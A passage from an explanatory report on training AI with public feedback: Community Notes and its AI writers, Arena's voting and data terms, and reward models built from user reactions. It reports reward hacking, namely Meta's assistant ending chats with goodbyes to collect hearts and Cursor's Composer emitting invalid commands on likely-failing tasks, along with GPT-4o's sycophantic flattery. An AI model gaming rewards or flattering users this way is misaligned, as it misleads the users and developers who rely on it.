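The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The two *f* terms are positions on a scale of viewpoints, one for the rater and one for the note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note with an iₙ of at least 0.40 appeared publicly, one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

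The software works out the viewpoint scale from the ratings alone, without being told who is on the left or the right. It looks for values that make its predictions match how people actually rated. It also penalizes large values, and the penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint terms. The software therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint before attributing anything to a note's helpfulness.

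For example, suppose two notes have ten raters each and μ is 0.3. All the raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and each is at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from raters at +1 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from raters at −1 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
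| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Shown to everyone |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the rater at −1, which matches the ratings. For note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone, which matches the average in both groups. The penalties would change these numbers a little. The old 84% rule would have shown note A and rejected note B.

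Survey experiments on Twitter (now X) supported the change. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. The figure for the new method fell to 26% in a larger survey the following April. Republicans in particular found the new method's notes more helpful than the old rule's, by about 10 percentage points.

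The software excludes some volunteers' ratings. The 2022 version ran once to produce provisional results, then ran again using only raters whose early ratings had matched those results at least 66% of the time. This check and a similar one on people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude people who honestly and consistently disagree with the rest.

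### Training AI models to write the notes

In June 2025, researchers at several universities and members of X's team proposed using these ratings to train AI models. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) suggested that both people and AI models write notes, but only people rate them. They called the training method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

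Under their proposal, a reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected value of iₙ and use it as the reward. In the example above, this reward would favour notes like B, whereas a model trained on the plain share of helpful ratings would learn to write more notes like A.

Li and colleagues saw several risks in this. Because the reward measures whether people with different views find a note helpful, a model could learn to write persuasive but false notes. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so the researchers suggested an extra reward for notes that try something new. AI models might produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate, and human writers might lose interest and leave.

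X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can enter their own, but the largest by far is the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team built. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how volunteers' judgements shape it at almost every stage:

- One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, X's chatbot, with additional training on what people had previously found helpful.
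- Another customised version of Grok, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether raters will approve a draft and rejects those that look weak.
- After the Community Writer submits a note, a simpler model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The aim is the same as in the 2025 proposal, but Miller and colleagues don't describe Grok's training in enough detail to show whether it uses the proposed reward.

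In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% since their launch. Human writers still matter, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal. These figures come from the team that built the system, but outside observers give a similar account. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, AI writes half of all notes, and the researcher DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers.

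Volunteers on Community Notes know more about what they are judging than voters on Reddit do. X labels AI-written notes on the rating form, and the ratings decide whether a note appears. But people rate notes to inform other readers, and training Grok is a further use of their work. X tells prospective contributors that it publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit and analyse them. X can train its own model on the volunteers' ratings, but Miller and colleagues note that it prohibits developers from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model, meaning a large general-purpose one.

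Since February 2026, volunteers have also been able to improve AI drafts directly through Collaborative Notes. Grok writes a first version, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to adopt. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 211,850 pieces of feedback from the first three months. The notes improved with revision, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of other AI-written notes. This is partly because few people rate them, with a median of 5 raters per note against 23 for notes by people. They may also deal with harder posts, since about three-quarters of the posts had no other kind of note.

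Some volunteers used the suggestion box to object to the use of AI in Community Notes. De and colleagues classified 4.8% of suggestions as this kind of resistance, and Grok's revisions reflected only about 4% of those. That is unsurprising, because revising a note can't resolve an objection to AI. Volunteers can keep any AI-written note from appearing by rating it as unhelpful, but the rating form doesn't let them vote on whether their ratings should train Grok.

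## Public voting on rival chatbots

Arena is a website where people use AI models for free and vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Unlike Reddit voters, Arena voters know they are judging AI models. They have a harder time knowing how their votes will be used, because Arena both publishes rankings and supplies AI companies with data for improving their models.

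### From a prompt to the leaderboard

In the main mode, called Battle, a visitor types a prompt and Arena sends it to two models without showing their names. If the visitor asks for a polite email turning down a wedding invitation, for example, two emails appear side by side, and the visitor picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena reveals the names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. Arena draws a new pair of models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

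Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, so every vote is already in the form of preference data. Unlike a simple count of wins, the formula accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. The published scores follow the chess rating scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. Models several places apart on the leaderboard can therefore be almost equally popular.

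Visitors contribute in other modes too. In Side by Side, they choose two models by name and vote. These votes don't affect the rankings, but Arena keeps the prompts and choices for research. In Direct mode, they chat with one model and don't vote, but Arena still collects the prompts. The data listed in Arena's *Privacy Policy* also includes implicit feedback, such as whether someone highlighted or copied an answer.

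In a battle, a company that runs its own model receives the prompt before anyone votes, because the model needs it to answer. Arena may later share conversations and results as well, and it shares more when the model is not yet public.

### Votes on unreleased models

AI companies can enter unreleased models in Battle mode under codenames. A visitor who votes for one of these learns the codename but not which company made the model. Arena's current leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains the rules. Arena tests the model until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results privately and removes the model from the site. It also shares conversation data with the company so that the company can improve the model.

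Users vote on public models in a similar way, but the maker can't stop the test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. Those votes therefore help inform everyone who reads the leaderboard, while votes on a codenamed model mainly help one company decide what to release, and the public may never see the result.

Arena guarantees that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model being tested privately. The policy gives no figure for the actual share.

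Arena discloses the practice in its FAQ, where it explains the codenames and presents them as a benefit, since visitors get early access to new models and a say in which ones go forward. This is a fair description of product testing, although visitors don't know whose models they are testing.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these tests. It combines data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, the company behind Aya, and had entered its models on the leaderboard. They began asking questions after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. Their interest in the leaderboard, which they disclose, is a reason to read their criticism alongside Arena's reply.

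To find hidden tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

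A company that tests many variants can publish the best result and drop the rest. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points over one that enters a single typical variant, and with 50 points it gains about 100. The dispute over the size of the advantage is largely about this spread. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation was no evidence about the real site because the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

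The researchers also ran a test on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a company that can publish only the higher-scoring copy still moves ahead of four other models by chance.

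The identical copies also took up visitors' time. Singh and colleagues used only two to limit this, but they didn't tell Arena that the copies were the same, so voters could hardly have known.

Arena had a better answer on accuracy. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so luck in the earlier tests has less effect as new votes arrive. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero with more votes. Any lasting gain would have to come from a variant that voters actually prefer, and Arena thinks it is good to help companies find that variant.

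This answers the worry that the scores of released models are badly wrong, but it doesn't address the advantage a company gets from learning from voters 27 times while a competitor learns once. Willison, commenting on Arena's first statements on X, also objected that unpublished scores hide useful information about how well each company is doing.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice had been secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also pointed to the rules on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. In that policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had promised to make the selection of models public. But until the study appeared, Arena had not undertaken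 to state explicitly that companies could test several variants at once. Voters and small developers could therefore have known that private testing took place, but it would have been hard for them to guess how much.

### Who gets the data, and what it is worth

Companies that test private variants gain data as well as scores, because each added variant receives more prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some companies' models more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

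The researchers estimated that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles and that the study had counted only a fraction of them. But the study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

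To test whether the data was useful, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena's visitors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer to each prompt. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

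| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly. Part of the increase may be due to visitors repeating their own and each other's prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so training on one month's prompts helps prepare a model for the next month's battles.

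Arena rejected the conclusion that its data could more than double a model's performance on the site, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. ArenaHard's rankings normally have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but this might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts. The experiment shows a large gain on Arena-like questions but does not establish how many places a model would rise on the leaderboard. The copies also learned by imitation, so the result is better evidence for the value of visitors' conversations than for the value of their votes as a reward.

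Singh and colleagues think companies probably already use Arena's data to gain an advantage, but they could not observe any company's training directly. There is firmer evidence that one company tuned a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena described this entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to tighten its rules.

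### How the rules have changed since

LMArena kept several of the promises it made in its reply. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, it said every company could test multiple variants and promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired.

The May policy also marked a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if its maker had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena later extended this protection. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that Arena had tested anonymously remained preliminary until enough new votes arrived. This rule still applies. Arena has not adopted the researchers' two strongest proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently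 and to limit each company to about three variants at a time.

The company's rules on data have loosened in at least one respect. In May 2025, it promised to publish prompts and answers only "so long as users have consented" to their inclusion in a public dataset. The current policy doesn't include that condition and relies on software to remove personal and sensitive details before publication. The older policy also gave the maker of an unreleased model a sample of at most 20% of the votes, a cap that is absent from the current policy.

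### What visitors are told and what they grant

The FAQ is for people who want to know what a vote does. The legal commitments are in the privacy policy and in Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated 23 February 2026. These overlap with the FAQ but allow much more.

| Subject | What the FAQ tells visitors | What the legal documents allow |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Conversations support the community, improve the service and advance reliable AI | Arena may use content "for all legal purposes" and earn money from it |
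| AI companies | Arena shares conversations in "private evaluations with model providers" | AI companies may use content to develop and improve their own products |
| Identity | Arena removes identifying details before it publishes data or shares it with a company | Arena may share "other personal information" with AI companies and may publish data that includes personal information |
| Duration | No information | The licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" |

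The FAQ says that AI companies receive data and that Arena earns its money by selling evaluations. It doesn't say that Arena can pass the licence on to others, or that an AI company may have no duty to keep a prompt confidential. It is also confusing about publication, because one answer explains why Arena openly shares conversations in research datasets, while another says that Arena doesn't release full conversation logs.

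The licence covers what people submit and the answers they receive. The terms do not name votes but define this content broadly enough to include them, and the privacy policy lists votes and ratings as user content. Visitors keep ownership of their content, but owning a vote matters little because it has no use outside the site.

People accept Arena's terms by using the service "in any way", including by browsing the website. Changes to the terms normally take effect as soon as Arena posts them, and it emails only account holders about important ones. Most disputes must go to individual arbitration instead of court, unless the user opts out by email within 30 days.

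The terms also forbid users to pay or accept "any compensation in exchange for votes". The ban appears alongside rules against manipulating the leaderboard, and without it a company could buy votes to reach the top. But it also means voters can't be paid for the judgements that Arena earns money from.

People who use Arena can refuse very little. The licence is subject to any account settings that Arena "may" offer, but the terms describe none that would limit it. The privacy policy gives everyone choices about marketing emails, cookies and account details, but none of these lets a visitor keep voting while withholding conversations from AI companies. Under the policy, using a company's model counts as an instruction to send that company the data.

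Arena's main legal basis for using people's data in research and product improvement is its "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that doesn't require consent. Europeans can object to this use. They can also ask Arena to delete their data, as can residents of some US states. Using the site without registering is the most private option, but Arena may then be unable to confirm a person's identity and could refuse the deletion request.

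### From university project to company

Grants and donations funded the original Chatbot Arena, according to TechCrunch's *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the project incorporated as a company in April 2025. Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang founded the company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project. LMArena announced the change as a new chapter for the same scientific work.

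In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors. By then the site had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, who together had 60 million conversations a month.

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations of how well a model serves people in fields such as software engineering, law and medicine. LMArena said that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies using its evaluations to improve their models. Visitors' votes can therefore influence a model even if its developer never trains on them directly, because the results guide the developer's decisions.

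Arena has grown very fast since then. *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos's message of thanks to the community, reported that annualised revenue (the current pace extended over a year) had passed $100 million. It also reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Arena's latest visitor figure as tens of millions a month.

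The change raises the question of whether early votes were repurposed, since the first voters gave their judgements to a university project with no product to sell. Their votes are a small part of the total, however. The site had collected just over 3 million votes by May 2025, so more than 95% of today's votes came after it became a company. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports that the community had cast 50 million votes by the January funding round.

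Arena is also finding ways to use visitors' activity that don't depend on votes, so someone who never votes can still help it produce a commercial evaluation. In Agent Mode, models carry out longer tasks, and Arena measures whether they finish them and how often they make things up. For its new alignment ranking, Arena checks whether models do things nobody asked for or falsely claim to have completed a task.

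### Whether free access is a fair exchange

*$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes the arrangement as free use of AI models in exchange for human evaluations. Angelopoulos goes further, telling voters that they keep a free and independent platform running and guide AI towards their values. He also compares voting on Arena to voting in a democracy.

There is a good case that visitors get a fair deal. They can try many expensive models in one place, including some not yet available elsewhere, and see a public ranking that helps them choose between products. Voting is also optional in practice, since Arena has roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

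The money at stake for each person is small too. Arena's annualised revenue of $100 million, divided among 10 million monthly visitors, comes to $10 each per year before costs. If different people visit in different months, each share is smaller. Many regular visitors would probably value their free access at more than that.

The same contributions look more valuable from the buyer's side. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, a developer would pay at least $82 million for 82 million votes. An anonymous visitor's vote is probably worth less than a paid annotator's, because paid annotators follow instructions and pass quality checks. But revenue from evaluations leaves out whatever AI companies gain from the conversations. An average also hides differences in effort, since someone who votes carefully hundreds of times gets the same free access as someone who never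 votes.

The comparison with democracy is less convincing. Arena's voters are self-selected, and Singh and colleagues observe that they skew towards software developers. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters don't choose Arena's rules, and they may never learn the result of a vote on a codenamed model. Voting for the better of two emails also gives them no say over how a company uses that vote.

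Free answers are probably a fair exchange for an occasional vote from a casual visitor. The terms are harder to defend, because they give Arena a permanent licence over what the visitor typed, even if Arena later stops offering the service for free. Arena could offer the same free access under a licence that people could end.

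## How ordinary users' ratings and reactions train chatbots

Most chatbot users never vote on Arena or join a volunteer project, but a company with millions of users can collect far more feedback from their reactions and behaviour than it could afford to buy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an unusually detailed account of one attempt to train on such feedback, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model partly to earn heart reactions from people using its general assistant, Meta AI. They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want.

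### From a heart to a reward

Users of Meta AI could press and hold on an answer and choose a heart. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to other signals partly because users who gave hearts tended to come back. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, since someone who already likes a product will probably both tap hearts and return.

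Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. A million ordinary conversations would have contained far too few hearts for training, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million conversations. At the natural rate, finding 100,000 distinct hearted answers would take about 100 million messages (100,000 ÷ 0.001).

Each training example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer and a label. The label was 1 if the answer had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. The other 900,000 examples were answers that nobody had hearted, so people who never rated anything supplied labels too. The training set therefore had nine times as much implicit feedback (missing hearts) as explicit feedback (hearts).

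The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart. In InstructGPT's comparisons, each vote moved two scores in opposite directions, but a reaction concerns only one answer. A heart pushes the prediction up in proportion to how far it is below 1, and a missing heart pushes it down in proportion to how far it is above 0. If the model gives a certain kind of answer a 10% chance of a heart, one heart pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.9 and each missing heart pushes it down with a strength of 0.1, so nine missing hearts cancel out one heart.

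Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can be trained well without pairs of answers to compare. They took a public dataset of paired answers from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on pairs. But a "bad" label meant that a person had rejected the answer, whereas a missing heart may mean only that the user didn't bother to react. The experiment therefore didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is how to interpret a missing reaction.

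The finished reward model still predicted hearts well. Given one hearted and one unhearted answer from new conversations, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. These scores had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, with the changes in hearts when Meta tried those versions on real users. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to be useful mainly for tone.

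### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both trained on annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
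|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million answers. The smaller increase is much less certain, because its margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million.

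Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of such a score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. It predicts that if two answers differ by 0.25, the gap between the first and last versions, people will choose the more helpful one about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

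Safety suffered partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model gave refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. They write that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their figures show losses in both.

The version with the highest weight on hearts also tended to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often tap a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Researchers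 call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

Goodbyes accounted for only part of the gain. The assistant also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users probably preferred a warmer chatbot. Han and colleagues judged that the lower weight struck a healthy balance.

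### Why a missing reaction is hard to interpret

Treating every missing reaction as a negative judgement is a mistake, because users may not react to a reply they like. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of copying text. People often copy a useful factual answer into their notes, but they seldom copy a friendly reply, however much they enjoyed it.

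Suppose 100 people read a factual answer, another 100 read a friendly reply, and 60 in each group are satisfied.

| | Factual answer | Friendly reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, and copied it | 30 | 1 |
| Satisfied, but didn't copy it | 30 | 59 |
| Not satisfied, and didn't copy it | 40 | 40 |

Both answers pleased the same number of people, but the company sees only how many copied the text. If it counts everyone else as dissatisfied, the factual answer looks thirty times as good. A reward model trained this way learns partly which subjects lead people to copy text and only partly which answers they like.

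The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, propose training a second model to estimate how likely a reader is to react at all. They can then count each silent reader as partly satisfied when training the chatbot. In the example, 59 of the 99 people who didn't copy the friendly reply liked it, so each should count as about 60% positive. For the factual answer, the figure is 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

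The company doesn't know these numbers, however. If one reader in a hundred copies an answer, perhaps 60 were satisfied and only one of them copied it, or perhaps only that one reader was satisfied. The proof that the method removes the bias assumes that it estimates these hidden groups correctly. The researchers tested the method on datasets of explicit ratings and simulated which ratings users would have revealed, so it still needs testing on real users' behaviour.

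### Why another team at Meta stopped training directly on reactions

Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's AI characters, ran into similar problems with real users. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments and whether a user would continue the conversation. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing agreed well with annotators' preferences between versions of the model. But the team found several biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

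One cause was the timing of users' feedback. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes are common, so their feedback rewarded flattery. The same habit produced the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment.

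The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type of conversation without assessing the answer. And users seemed to react to how a whole conversation had gone, so the reward model picked up their mood from earlier messages and gave too little weight to the reply it was supposed to score.

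A failed release added to the team's doubts. When Nie and colleagues tested the twelfth version of their model on users' conversations, a reward model scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had fitted the chatbot too closely to the reward model, and it capped such win rates at 65% for later versions.

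Nie and colleagues stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing both the biases and this failure. They still used two predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, to help rank candidate answers. They then trained the next version to imitate the best candidates.

Users' behaviour still had a large influence on the product. Meta tested each new version on real users for a week, typically with about a tenth of the traffic, and judged it by how many people used it and how much they used it. So even people who never tapped a reaction could help decide which model Meta kept.

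### The thumbs-up and ChatGPT's flattery problem

OpenAI had a much more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

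OpenAI described a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several changes in the update, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward had "likely" amplified the problem. The company has not said how much weight the ratings had, and outsiders can't work out how much of the change they caused.

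Users' approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the new model was ready. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who responded well. Some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model because of the users' response. A live test that measures the same kind of approval used in training can't reliably detect that a model has become sycophantic.

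*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret it after spending the money, but a thumbs-up records only the initial enjoyment. OpenAI kept using ratings, and it had some reason to. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, and users' feedback after the release helped reveal the problem. The company also planned to add a testing stage for some updates, in which users who opted in would give direct feedback before release.

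### Training on accepted code suggestions

Coding assistants get more practical feedback, because programmers have to decide whether to use the code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on these decisions. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

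They explain the reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to make the first suggestion and withhold the second. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

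The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones, which is an improvement for people who find the suggestions distracting.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, and described it in March 2026, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect users' responses, retrain the model, test it and release the new version in about five hours. In a live comparison, two signals that don't require programmers to rate anything improved. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

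Reward hacking appeared here too. Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally threw out examples in which a command was invalid, so the model wasn't penalised for them. It started producing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. At Meta, a missing thumbs-up had made clarifying questions look bad, so whether training encouraged or discouraged them depended on how each company scored the absence of a reaction.

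Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The two faults in Composer show that the reward can fail to capture what users want, although Cursor found and corrected both.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has also expanded its use of this feedback. In March 2026, it announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on individual users' interactions with its Copilot assistant unless they opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The data includes the suggestions users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' interactions had already raised the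 share of suggestions that users accepted in several programming languages, but gave no figures.

Copilot's developers are cautious about treating acceptance as approval. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft technical report, describes a model whose reward comes from an AI judge. The team calibrated the judge against programmers' recorded acceptances and dismissals of suggestions, revising its instructions over 24 rounds until its verdicts stopped getting closer to the programmers' decisions. Users' clicks therefore influence the model through the judge, rather than directly rewarding or punishing individual suggestions.

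The team had found that filtering examples by recorded outcomes and simple rules kept weak edits and discarded useful ones. The team also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes. When it first tried to make one model handle every kind of suggestion, the number remaining after 30 seconds fell by 19%. The team suspected that programmers were accepting some suggestions that started well but were too short, then rewriting or deleting them because the rest was missing, so it trained the next version with an additional AI judge that rejects incomplete code.

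### What a click means and what training makes of it

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on how the editor displays it. The Copilot team ran live tests that changed the editor's behaviour but kept the model the same. When the editor stopped bringing back ignored suggestions in a different form, dismissals per user fell by 22%. When it waited for the full suggestion instead of revealing it gradually, acceptances fell by 10%. A programmer who dismisses a suggestion on its second appearance may just be annoyed at seeing it again, but training on raw dismissals would treat the dismissal as a judgement of the code.

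Meta's hearts changed meaning in a similar way. A user who taps a heart on a goodbye is probably being friendly or grateful for the whole conversation. The training data attached the heart to the last message, and the reward model used it to predict how other people would respond to similar messages. None of those users had asked for more goodbyes. Collecting more hearts wouldn't have solved this, because people would have kept tapping them at the end of chats.

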